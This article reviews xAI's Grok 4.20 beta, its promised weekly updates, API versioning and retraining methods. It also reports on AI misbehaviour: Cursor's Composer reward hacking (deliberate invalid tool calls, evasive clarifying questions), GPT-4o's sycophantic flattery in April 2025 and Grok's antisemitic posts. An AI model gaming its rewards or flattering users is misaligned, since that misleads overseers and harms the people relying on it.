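# Grok 4.20's weekly updates and the Beta 2 release

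## What Grok 4.20 was when its beta opened

Grok 4.20 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one fragment after another. Its maker, xAI, opened a public beta, a release for people to try before the finished version, on 17 February 2026. People use the model as a chatbot on grok.com, in phone apps and on the social network X. Elon Musk founded xAI, an American company, with eleven researchers in March 2023, and it released its first Grok model that November. In March 2025 xAI combined with the company that owns X, and on 2 February 2026 Musk's spaceflight company, SpaceX, bought xAI and made it a subsidiary. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and to SpaceXSI in October.

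Musk said that the new model "is able to learn rapidly" and would improve every week, with release notes. The company announced Beta 2 on 3 March. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, lists five improvements: the model follows instructions better, makes fewer false statements about what it can do or has done ("capability hallucination"), produces better text in LaTeX (a notation for mathematical formulas), triggers image search more reliably, and displays several images at once more reliably.

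A company can change a chatbot within a week in several ways, most of which leave the model itself unchanged. Judging whether Grok 4.20 learned anything from one week to the next therefore requires knowing the product's parts and which of them changed.

### Grok 4 and Grok 4.1

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its output. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints with the same product name can behave differently. Training begins with a long main run on general text, which teaches the model language and gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including whether it keeps to a word limit, turns down a request, or looks something up before replying.

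xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after Grok had posted antisemitic content on X, as CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* pointed out. The announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), put most of the progress down to reinforcement learning. This is post-training in which the model produces answers, a grader scores each one, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. xAI ran it on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 graphics processors, with more than ten times the computation it had used before. Part of that training taught the model to use tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a program that runs code, that the model can call. Grok 4 wrote its own search queries and could look through posts on X as well as the open web.

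Grok 4 was first available to SuperGrok and X Premium+ subscribers, and to developers through the API. A more expensive plan, SuperGrok Heavy, gave access to Grok 4 Heavy, which ran several agents in parallel on the same question to consider more than one hypothesis. Grok 4 Heavy was the forerunner of Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode.

Grok 4.1 followed on 17 November 2025, this time for all users. They could choose it by name in the app's model menu or get it through Auto mode, in which the app picks the model. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company used the reinforcement learning system it had built for Grok 4 to train the new model's style, personality and helpfulness. Replies can't be checked for warmth or tact against an answer key, so xAI used other reasoning models to grade them. It also used post-training to reduce factual hallucinations, which are false statements about the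 world that the model presents as true.

The way xAI rolled out Grok 4.1 matters more for what came later than the model's scores. From 1 to 14 November, before any announcement, xAI sent a growing share of live traffic on grok.com, X and the phone apps to preliminary builds of the model. In blind comparisons on that traffic, the new model's replies won 64.78% of the time against those of the model then in service. The figure is xAI's own and measures preference, not accuracy. But the rollout shows that xAI could put new checkpoints in front of users within a fortnight, and compare them there, three months before Musk promised weekly improvement.

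### The beta and its two modes

Grok 4.20 was not the default model at first, so users had to select it by hand. xAI called the beta public, though the plans it later named were paid ones. On 19 March, in the beta's fifth week, the official Grok account announced that Grok 4.20 was available to SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers worldwide. *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning* (2026), from the news site LatestLY, quoted the post and treated it as the launch. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* for the API list Grok 4.20 and a multi-agent version of it under 10 March, so for the first three weeks most outsiders could test the model only by typing into the app.

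xAI's fullest official description of the model is the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a document on its safety tests dated 7 April, seven weeks after the beta opened. According to the card, the model takes in text and images and produces text, and xAI can run it in single-agent or multi-agent mode. In single-agent mode, one instance of the model handles the whole request. Most of the card's results come from what xAI calls the "final deployed checkpoint", but outside evaluators tested an earlier snapshot. At least two checkpoints have therefore carried the name Grok 4.20, so readers need to check which one a test result belongs to.

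In multi-agent mode, a single request starts several agents at once. According to *Multi Agent*, xAI's guide for developers, the agents search, reason and exchange findings, and a leader agent sums up the discussion and writes the answer. Developers can choose four agents or sixteen, and sixteen cost more and take longer. The consumer app used four, which the Grok account described as independent agents that "debate each other". The page *grok 4 2* in an unofficial collection of system prompts names them as Grok, the leader, and Harper, Benjamin and Lucas. xAI presents the two modes as ways of running one model and mentions that each sub-agent has its own instructions, so the division of labour probably comes from those instructions rather than from separately trained models. xAI returns the leader's tool calls and final response to developers but encrypts everything the other agents wrote,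 so the person asking sees little of the discussion. The guide gives no rule for how the leader settles disagreements.

### From a user's message to the screen

When a user sends a message, the product adds a system prompt. The model processes the combined text, may call tools, and writes an answer, which the app displays. xAI can change any of these steps without changing the others.

The first step is selecting the checkpoint that will answer. In the app, this depends on the model menu or Auto mode. In the API, developers send a model name, which may be an alias that the provider can point to a newer version. xAI tells developers that a plain model name generally leads to the latest stable version and a name ending in "latest" leads to the newest one. A name containing a date refers to a version meant to stay fixed. For example, according to xAI's release notes, the alias grok-voice-latest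 began pointing to Grok Voice 3.0 on 14 October 2026, and software that used it moved to the new model without any action by its developers. xAI can also put a new checkpoint behind the "Grok 4.20" label in the app's menu without changing the label.

The next part is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the product places before the user's message. The model reads both as one text, along with any earlier turns of the conversation. The unofficial copy in *grok 4 2* includes an instruction to reconsider an answer when a user corrects it, but to push back if confident in the facts. xAI can rewrite such a line without any training, and the new wording will go out with the next message. It can also separately adjust the input filter it uses to refuse requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

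A small edit to the system prompt can have large effects. xAI partly blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on prompt text that included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison noticed that this line did not appear in the history of system prompts that xAI publishes on GitHub. xAI was updating that history by hand. The published prompts are useful evidence, but outsiders cannot rely on them to show every change or when it was made.

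The model then turns this text into an answer. It reads and writes in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and it produces many that the user never sees. In *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*, Cloudflare, an internet company that passes its customers' requests on to xAI, published complete recordings of several exchanges with the dated version grok-4.20-multi-agent-0309. In one, a user asks what the three laws of thermodynamics are. The question is seven words long, but the input was 11,014 tokens, with no instructions from the developer and no tools switched on. Most of that input was presumably xAI's own instructions and text that the agents passed to one another. Of the 3,159 output tokens, 2,704 were reasoning, which leaves about 450 for the answer.

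At this point, the model learns in the ordinary sense only when xAI trains it further and puts the new weights, saved as a checkpoint, into service. xAI can also change the model's answers without further training by altering the number of agents, the amount of reasoning allowed before an answer, or how randomly each token is chosen. Users might well notice these changes, even though they don't teach the model anything.

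If a request calls for outside information, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its input. xAI's servers run the tool and add the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the model writes a final answer. In another of Cloudflare's recordings, the user asks for the week's top news about xAI in three bullet points. The response lists four searches and the opening of one web page, but the usage count at the end shows 21 web search calls. The sub-agents, whose activity xAI keeps out of the response, probably made the other 16. The exchange used 98,165 input tokens, and the answer consisted of three bullet points and a closing sentence.

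xAI can adjust Grok 4.20's tools by adding a new one, replacing the search engine behind one, or rewording the description of when the model should use it. The model outputs only text, so it relies on tools for images. On grok.com and X, xAI connects it to a separate product, Grok Imagine, to make pictures. If Grok fails to look for a photograph when a user wants one, xAI might train the model to call the search tool more readily, or might rewrite the tool's description.

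The model writes its answers in plain text with markup. The Cloudflare recordings show this raw text, which uses a simple notation called Markdown, with pairs of asterisks around words that should appear in bold and number signs in front of headings. The app has its own notation for pictures and files. *grok 4 2* lists four "render components", pieces of text that the app should replace with an image from a search, an image from Grok Imagine, an edited image, or a file. A row of photographs therefore appears only if the model has written the lines that stand for it in the right form. xAI can make this more likely by training the model on the notation or by explaining it in the system prompt.

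In the last step, the app converts the markup into bold type, formulas and pictures. This step is handled by conventional software, which xAI can repair without changing the model or its instructions. Faults here are easy to mistake for faults elsewhere. In July 2025 Willison wrote that xAI seemed to have decided to stop Grok from revealing its system prompt, then added that the cause might be an interface bug, because the prompt apparently contained XML tags (labels in angle brackets) that the interface failed to display properly. Similarly, when a formula appears as a string of backslashes and braces, the user can't tell from the screen whether the model wrote bad notation or the app failed to convert good notation.

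## The weekly updates promised and the updates on record

Outsiders can hardly check Musk's claim that Grok 4.20 learns rapidly, because only xAI can see what happens to the weights. His promise of weekly improvements with release notes is easier to check. Release notes are public and dated, so anyone can see whether one came out each week.

Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) also quotes a post in which Musk said the model would be "about an order of magnitude smarter and faster than Grok 4" by the end of the beta. Musk named no test for "smarter".

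xAI had promised weekly progress before. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated 3 November 2023, the company called its first chatbot "the best we could do with 2 months of training" and expected it to "improve rapidly with each passing week with your help". At that point xAI was offering a prototype to a limited number of people in the United States, and it wanted their feedback before a wider release. Weekly improvement meant developers repairing an unfinished product as complaints came in. The next numbered model, Grok-1.5, followed 21 weeks later, on 29 March 2024. The 2026 promise added release notes, and it gave a different reason for the pace: an ability of the model, where the 2023 announcement had mentioned the help of users.

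### The dated record

Much of the record consists of posts on X by Musk and the Grok account. Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, dates several of these posts on its blog. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Heavy Is Here* (2026) covers a post of 18 February about Heavy, a version that runs more agents, and Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026) covers the first half of March. Basenor is less reliable on other matters. On 19 March it still described API access as "coming soon", nine days after xAI had opened it. OpenRouter's *xAI* and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* supply later dates. Both companies resell access to the model, and OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many other models as well.

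| Date in 2026 | Day of the beta | Event | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 0 | Public beta opens | New model | Basenor |
| 18 February | 1 | Musk announces Heavy in public beta | Way of running the model | Basenor |
| 3 March | 14 | Beta 2, with five listed changes | Update with a note | Basenor |
| 4 March | 15 | Custom agents start to reach users; Musk announces them on 8 March | Product feature | Basenor |
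| 10 March | 21 | Developers get Grok 4.20 through the API | Wider access | SpaceXSI |
| 12 March | 23 | Musk mentions a coming Beta 3 | Statement | Basenor |
| 18 March | 29 | Musk says major upgrades are landing every week | Statement | Basenor |
| 19 March | 30 | Grok account announces the four-agent feature for subscribers worldwide | Wider access | Basenor |
| 31 March | 42 | OpenRouter lists the model without "beta" in its name | New name | OpenRouter |
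| 7 April | 49 | System card | Safety document | xAI |
| 14 April | 56 | Google Cloud offers the model for general use | Wider access | Google Cloud |

Of the events in the table after the beta opened, only Beta 2 came with a public description of better model behaviour. Some of that improvement may come from changes to the system prompt or the app. LatestLY also reported the Beta 2 changes, so a shop's blog isn't the only source for the list.

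Custom agents let a user set up as many as four agents, each with its own personality and focus. xAI can build this feature without changing the weights, by placing the user's instructions before the conversation. Heavy changes how many agents work on a request, and opening the API or adding subscribers changes who can use the model.

Counting posts would also overstate the number of upgrades, because xAI and Musk announced the same ones more than once. Musk announced Heavy on 18 February and again on 19 March. He presented Grok 4.20 as new on 9 March, three weeks into the beta, and confirmed its release on 18 March.

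Beta 2 is the last numbered beta with a release announcement on record. In his post of 12 March, Musk called the Beta 2 version of Heavy "extremely fast for deep analysis" and said that Beta 3 would bring "many fixes and functionality gains". He gave no date, and he may have meant only Heavy. Neither Beta 3 nor Beta 4 appears in the developer release notes or in xAI's list of API names for Grok 4.20. QOSHE's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Powers xAI Advances as Model Tops Benchmarks* (2026), published on 15 April, still treated Beta 2 as the current version. This is weak evidence that no later beta had been released, since a journalist can easily miss a small update. xAI may have shipped the promised fixes without a number, or it may have saved them for its next model, which entered beta five weeks after Musk's post.

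### One list of changes in seven weeks

Seven weekly updates were due in the 49 days from the opening of the beta to the system card, the first on 24 February and the last on 7 April. Only one of the seven, the 3 March update, has a public note listing what changed. Extending the period to 17 April, when the next model's beta opened, adds an eighth due date but no further note.

A looser count would include anything users or developers could notice. The first week would then have Heavy, the second Beta 2, the third custom agents and the API, the fifth the announcement to subscribers worldwide, and the sixth the new name in the API. The fourth week would have only Musk's remark about Beta 3, and the seventh only the system card. But most of these events could have happened without any change to the model's weights after launch, and Musk had promised improvements to a model that learns.

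An update may have shipped without a release note, and there is good reason to think xAI makes changes it doesn't record. It did so with the preliminary builds of Grok 4.1 in November 2025. The developer release notes also leave out major releases. Between the Grok 4.20 entry on 10 March and the Grok 4.5 entry on 8 July, SpaceXSI added notes on thirteen other dates, about speech, files, billing and search, but none mentions Grok 4.3, a new model that xAI released in that period. New checkpoints of an existing model could also be missing from the notes.

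The names of API versions are a better clue, since the four digits in them stand for a month and a day. *Grok 4.20*, xAI's documentation page for the version dated 0309, includes an older name for an "experimental beta" dated 0304. So xAI seems to have prepared one version dated 4 March, the day after Beta 2, and another dated 9 March. A five-day gap would fit weekly updates, but xAI published no description of what changed between the versions, and a new date in a name does not guarantee new weights.

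Musk also said on 18 March that major upgrades were landing weekly. He was in a position to know, but he had made the promise himself, and he didn't list the changes, so users couldn't check the claim. Musk or xAI's staff may have described smaller fixes in other posts on X, but those posts aren't a numbered series, so a missing update is hard to spot.

Silent updates to a beta are not unusual in the industry, and some companies have rules for them. Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* allows silent updates to preview models but not to generally available ones, which customers can rely on. Mistral also reserves names ending in "latest" for generally available models, while xAI used such names for the beta, including grok-4.20-beta-latest. Musk had told users to expect notes with the updates to Grok, so on the public record xAI did not keep that part of the promise, however often it changed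 the model. It remains unclear whether the model improved every week.

### What developers received

When developers got Grok 4.20 on 10 March, the release notes entry linked to the multi-agent documentation but didn't list changes from the beta in the app. No later entry describes an update to Grok 4.20. xAI did describe an earlier model update, grok-2-1212, which it released in December 2024, a month after opening its API. It said the new version had better accuracy, instruction following and multilingual abilities.

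xAI's documentation suggests that no later version of Grok 4.20 reached developers. The version grok-4.20-0309-reasoning has fifteen aliases. They include the plain name grok-4.20, the name ending in "latest", several names with "beta" in them and the experimental name dated 0304. All of them lead to the version dated 9 March. A developer who asked for the newest Grok 4.20 therefore gets the same model as one who asked for the version of 9 March. Since grok-4.20-beta-0309 and grok-4.20-0309 are now the same model too, dropping the word "beta" probably changed the label and nothing else.

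The dates in Grok 4.20's model names still hadn't changed by the summer. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026), an outside log of edits to xAI's documentation, records in its 6 July entry that xAI added three versions of Grok 4.20 to its price tables: one that reasons before it answers, one that doesn't, and the multi-agent version. The log lists them as new models, but all three names contain 0309. They were new only to the tables, where fixed text had replaced text that the website used to fill in automatically. xAI's *Models*, a price list from the weeks when Grok 4.5 was the newest model, includes the same three versions and no later version of Grok 4.20.

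Meanwhile, xAI kept improving the service around the model. On 27 May, 85 days after Beta 2 had improved image search in the app, xAI gave developers a setting that lets Grok search directly for images and return them in an answer. The setting required no change to the model's weights, but an application that used it would have immediately looked more capable to its users.

### What a dated version keeps fixed

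Suppose a teacher uses Grok 4.20 in the app, and a publisher's software calls grok-4.20-0309-reasoning through the API. xAI then finishes a new checkpoint that follows instructions better but writes longer answers. It can start serving that checkpoint under the app's "Grok 4.20" label the same afternoon. The next morning, the teacher sees longer answers under the same label. The publisher's software keeps getting answers of about the same length as before from the old weights, until the publisher chooses another version.

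xAI describes dated names as suited to "workflows that demand consistency" and states that it will not update the versions behind them. For most users, however, xAI recommends an alias, because an alias brings the latest features automatically. That is sensible advice for someone building a casual chatbot. It is risky for a publisher whose software has to read every answer in a fixed format, since a model can become better on average and still break that format.

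The guarantee has limits even for software that uses a dated name. For example, the name of the experimental version dated 0304 now leads to the version of 9 March. xAI may never have meant an experimental name to last, or both names may always have referred to the same weights. Either way, a developer cannot assume that the date in a request matches the date of the model it reaches.

A dated name more often loses its model because the model is retired. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 under the API name grok-4-0709 and retired it ten months later, according to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*. Requests that use the old name now go to Grok 4.3, with reasoning effort set to low, and are billed at Grok 4.3's prices. xAI told developers they did not need to change their code. The redirect prevents error messages, but it also lets a program switch to a different model without its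 owner noticing.

A dated name also doesn't specify much of what surrounds the weights, including xAI's own instructions and the terms of service. OpenRouter and Google Cloud list Grok 4.20 with a context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) of two million tokens, while xAI's page now lists one million. OpenRouter charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. xAI now charges $1.25 and $2.50, or double that once a request reaches 200,000 tokens. The resellers may have kept their original figures, but a request of 1.5 million tokens would fit within their limit and exceed xAI's.

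Developers can detect part of this by keeping records. xAI's API reference, also titled *Models*, describes a request that returns a list of available models. For each language model, the list gives the main name, all aliases, the creation time, a version number and a "fingerprint" of the system configuration that hosts the model. A program can save this list every day and compare it with the previous one. If an alias has moved to another entry, xAI has switched the model behind it. If the fingerprint has changed under the same name, xAI has changed something in how it runs the model, though not necessarily the weights. The version number is less useful because Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 both have version 1.0 in xAI's sample response.

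For each request, the log should include the time, the model names in the request and the response, the developer's system prompt, the reasoning setting and the tools switched on. Both names are needed because they can differ. When xAI retired an image model on 2 November 2026 and redirected its requests to a cheaper setting of a newer model, responses through xAI's software kit gave the replacement's name. A developer who had logged only the requested name would have missed the switch.

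Developers can see from a log that something changed, but they need a test to find out whether the change matters. They usually keep a fixed set of requests from real use, each with a result that a program or a person can check, such as a word limit or a correct total. They rerun the set whenever an alias or fingerprint changes, and before moving to a new version. Each request needs several runs because the model's output is partly random. If 45 of 50 answers pass one week and 42 pass the next, the difference could easily be due to chance.

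Testing the app is harder because testers can note the date, the chosen mode and the menu label, but can't choose a dated version. Once xAI replaces a checkpoint there, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on the old one. Anyone comparing Beta 2 with the first beta therefore had to save answers from the first beta before 3 March.

### Releases after Grok 4.20

xAI soon moved on to other models. Apidog (2026), the blog of a company that sells tools for working with APIs, dates the Grok 4.3 beta to 17 April, only ten days after Grok 4.20's system card. Developers got Grok 4.3 on 30 April, and general availability followed on 6 May. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company pitched it as a tool for coding and agent work more than as a chatbot for consumers. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September.

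Starting with Grok 4.20, the models reached the API 51, 69, 35 and 40 days apart, an average of about seven weeks. These are releases with new names that developers can choose or ignore, and their timing is little evidence of how often xAI changed the models in the app between them.

On 28 June, Musk also promised that the company would release new models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The company released a new Grok model in each of July, August and September, but it is less clear that all of them were trained from scratch. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) presents that model as building on Grok 4.5, with a longer run of supplemental training. The company also had Grok 4.5 rewrite the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, the kind of post-training in which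 a model learns to imitate such examples. This sounds more like further work on an existing model than a fresh start, although the announcement doesn't settle the point.

The monthly releases then stopped, and no new main Grok model came out in October or November. On 29 November, ten weeks after Grok 4.7, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) still listed Grok 4.8 as in beta testing, with no release date.

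## What "rapid learning" could mean and what xAI disclosed

Musk opened the beta with a short post on X, which the technology site KOCPC quoted in full. He asked for critical feedback and wrote that, unlike earlier versions of Grok, this one was "able to learn rapidly, so there will be improvements every week". He presented the weekly improvements as a result of the model's own ability to learn, but didn't explain what that ability was. He also didn't say that xAI would train the model on the feedback, though readers may infer this because he asked for criticism alongside the claim about learning.

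A company can improve a chatbot within a week by rewriting the model's instructions, fixing the software around it, retraining it on a batch of collected conversations, or updating its weights almost continuously from live use. Any of these could appear in a weekly release note, but only the last two change the model's weights.

### How "learn rapidly" became an "architecture"

Many articles about Grok 4.20 credit xAI with a "Rapid Learning Architecture", but Musk's post doesn't mention an architecture. In machine learning, that term refers to how the layers of a model's network work and connect.

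The earliest recorded use of the phrase is in *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), which Basenor, an accessories shop, published on the day of Musk's post. The article cites only that post as its source for the news. Basenor also guesses at the method, writing that weekly improvement "suggests xAI has implemented continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning techniques". KOCPC went further and credited Musk with saying that the Grok series was using "this architecture" for the first time, but the Musk quotation directly below doesn't include that claim.

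By March, "rapid learning" looked like an official term. Basenor now capitalized it and put it in quotation marks, and Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026) reported that xAI had introduced it as a feature, with weekly updates based on how people used the model. The article also noted that xAI had published no explanation of how versions would work under these updates.

A second description is of a weekly cycle of "deploy, collect, learn, and validate". The earliest version on record is a 20 February article by Mordi, a writer for the site AIgazine, who relied on someone called tetsuo. In this account, xAI gathers user feedback, trains on it, and compares versions on live users before each release. A third phrase, "recursive intelligence growth", comes from gentic.news' *Grok's Weekly Evolution* (2026), an AI-generated article based on posts by an X account called @kimmonismus. The article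 attributes the phrase to xAI and lists techniques the company "likely employs".

No known xAI document supports the "architecture" or the four-step cycle. The cycle could still be accurate, because it resembles how other companies retrain chatbots. But the articles don't independently confirm each other, because they trace back to one sentence by Musk and a couple of pseudonymous accounts.

### Rewriting instructions and repairing software

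Suppose users complain that Grok writes 180 words when they ask for 100. The quickest response is to edit the system prompt. An engineer adds a line about keeping to word limits, tests it on a few dozen requests and deploys it, perhaps within an hour. An engineer can also change the written descriptions of tools this way.

A prompt edit works when the model already has an ability but fails to use it. If the model is bad at judging how long its answer will be, an instruction to write 100 words won't help much. Each new line in the prompt can also disturb other behaviour. A strong instruction to be brief may get the model to keep to word limits but make its answers to hard questions too thin. According to xAI's system card, Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more closely than earlier models did. Prompt edits, including mistaken ones, should therefore have more effect on it.

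Software repairs start from a bug report. A programmer changes the code around the model, tests the change and releases it, which can take anything from an hour to several days. Website changes reach users when they reload the page, while a phone app may need a new version. A software repair is the right way to fix a formula that the app displays badly or a search tool that returns nothing. For the word limits, the software could count the words and send an answer that is too long back to the model to be shortened, but this would make the reply slower.

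Software can also block what a model writes. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI said in a statement quoted by CBS News that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Such a check keeps bad text from being published, but the model can still produce it. The check also catches only what its rules or classifier recognise, and it may block harmless posts that look similar.

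### Retraining on a batch of conversations

To teach the model to judge length, xAI would have to change the weights. It could collect conversations in which users set a word limit and use them for reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses on length and quality. It would then test the new checkpoint and ship it. Training on a few thousand examples can be quick. Collecting good data usually takes longer, and so does checking the result, because a model that improves at one task may get worse at another.

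*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed account of such a process at Meta. It describes fifteen versions of a model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight to users between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month.

Each round began with conversations from the version then in service. Meta filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and limited each character to 3% of the sample so that a few popular ones wouldn't dominate. Annotators, people hired to judge answers, ranked pairs of replies and rewrote poor ones. The team used the rankings to train reward models, which predict which of two replies a person would prefer. The reward models then scored several candidate replies to the same message, and the team used the best ones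 for supervised fine-tuning. Next, the team ran a small round of training on pairs of better and worse replies to patch urgent safety and style problems, and finally used reinforcement learning.

Before releasing a version, Meta ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares their behavior. Each version typically got 10% of traffic for seven days. A test that long would leave no time for training in a weekly cycle, so a company would have to train one version while testing another, or shorten the test.

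Over the whole programme, the share of replies that followed instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, so repeated retraining can produce the kind of large gains xAI promised in Beta 2's first item. But Meta's main goal was engagement, meaning how many users came back and how much they chatted, and a character that people enjoy talking to doesn't necessarily answer correctly.

The twelfth version shows how this kind of training can fail. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, an unusually high figure, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's internal testers. In the A/B test, the number of people engaging barely changed, and engagement per user fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed the model towards replies that scored well with the reward model but that users liked no better. Nie and colleagues concluded that a win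 rate above 65% from their own reward model should count as a warning.

xAI had the raw material for this method well before Grok 4.20. In its consumer FAQ, xAI (2025) told users that it might train models on their conversations unless they opted out, and that it might use ratings they chose to submit even if they had. The help page of X describes similar rules for people who use Grok there. It also warns that, even after a user opts out, a model already in service may keep "learning as a result of its normal use". That sounds like continuous learning, but the sentence is about X features powered by Grok, with recommendations as the example. A recommendation system can adapt to a person by storing what they clicked on, so the sentence is poor evidence about the chatbot's weights.

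### Updating the weights every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described a much faster cycle for Composer, its model that writes and edits code on a programmer's instructions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor trains the model on what programmers do with its output. Daily Dose of DS, a data science teaching site, dates the account to March 2026, the month of Beta 2.

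Cursor starts by collecting billions of tokens from people's work with the current checkpoint. Its software turns their responses into rewards. For example, an edit that stays in the code raises the reward, and a dissatisfied reply from the programmer lowers it. Cursor uses these rewards to calculate how to adjust all the weights, then runs a set of tests to check that the new checkpoint isn't significantly worse at anything. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint and starts again. A full cycle takes about five hours.

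Even here, the weights stay fixed while a checkpoint is in service. A programmer's correction affects Composer's next reply only because it remains in the conversation. The method differs from monthly retraining in that the training data comes from the same checkpoint Cursor is about to update, or one very close to it. With older data, some of the rewards would concern mistakes the model no longer makes. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy even with fresh data, and that they need large batches to see progress.

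In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. These are useful gains for a product with many users, but an individual programmer would hardly notice them.

The main danger is reward hacking, in which training favours behaviour that earns a good score without doing the job. Cursor initially threw out examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Failing a task lowered the score but making an invalid call didn't, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

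The method would be harder to apply to a general chatbot. Programmers usually find out soon whether code works, and Cursor gets most of its feedback within an hour. Someone who asks Grok when a treaty was signed may never learn that the date was wrong, and may give a confident wrong answer a thumbs-up. The signals that are easy to collect from a chatbot, such as ratings and whether the user keeps chatting, measure satisfaction more than accuracy.

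xAI later acquired this expertise. As Axios reported, Grok 4.5 was the company's first release after it bought Cursor, and it trained the model alongside Cursor. That was in July 2026, four months after Beta 2. Cursor's account shows that frequent updates from live use were technically possible when Grok 4.20 was in beta, but it is no evidence that xAI was making them.

### How many comparisons a small gain requires

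With either kind of retraining, the company has to establish that the new checkpoint is better than the old one. A common way is to show people two unlabeled answers to the same request, one from each checkpoint, and ask which they prefer. If the checkpoints are equally good, the new one should win about half the time, though its share of wins in any sample will differ from half by chance.

Suppose people would prefer the new checkpoint 52% of the time across all possible requests. With 100 comparisons, chance alone typically moves the result by about five percentage points, so a two-point advantage is too small to detect reliably. With 4,900 comparisons, the typical chance error falls to about 0.7 points. Under the usual 5% standard of significance, the company would accept a difference as real if the new checkpoint won more than 51.4% of the comparisons, which it would do in about 80% of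 such tests.

The general formula, for a true preference p, a two-sided test at 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The number of comparisons, n, grows with the inverse square of the advantage. Halving the advantage means making about four times as many comparisons.

| True preference for the new checkpoint | Comparisons needed | Reading time at one minute each |
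|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 327 hours |
| 52% | 4,900 | 82 hours |
| 55% | 780 | 13 hours |
| 60% | 194 | 3 hours |
| 65% | 85 | 1.4 hours |

The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent and that none is a tie. Real tests often need more comparisons, for instance because the same person makes several of them.

Gains near the top of the table are realistic for frequent updates. Before launch, human judges preferred each new version of Meta's model to the previous one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. By the formula, confirming the largest of these gains would take about 3,100 comparisons and the smallest about 490,000. Fewer than 100 would usually be enough to detect Grok 4.1's advantage, a win rate of nearly 65%.

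xAI could collect thousands of comparisons easily. Fortune (2026) put Grok's audience in June at 117 million people, of whom 1.9 million paid. If one paying subscriber in a thousand judged three pairs of answers, xAI would have 5,700 comparisons. For an outside tester, 82 hours of reading every week is out of the question. So even if xAI had shipped a genuine 52% improvement every week, outsiders could not have confirmed it from one week to the next.

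Testers could have confirmed the total improvement. If small preferences add up as chess ratings assume, and each of seven weekly updates was preferred over the previous version 52% of the time, the last checkpoint would be preferred over the first about 64% of the time, which about 100 comparisons would be enough to detect. A tester who saved a hundred or so answers on the first day of the beta and repeated the requests seven weeks later would have learned more than one who ran a small test every week. Weekly tests can also mislead, because seven tests of a model that never changes have about a 16% chance of showing at least one significant improvement.

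### When users liked the wrong thing

A large and careful preference test can still lead a company to release a worse model, as happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

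OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. This one combined several changes that had looked good separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong. But people also tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

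OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on prepared test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that might have backed them up. It chose to give the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease.

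The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours to do safely. Changing the prompt was faster than restoring the old weights, and both took far less time than training the faulty model.

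OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user's rating arrives seconds after the answer, while the consequences of bad advice may take weeks to appear. A shorter release cycle makes this worse because it leaves less time for those consequences to appear before the next round of training. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

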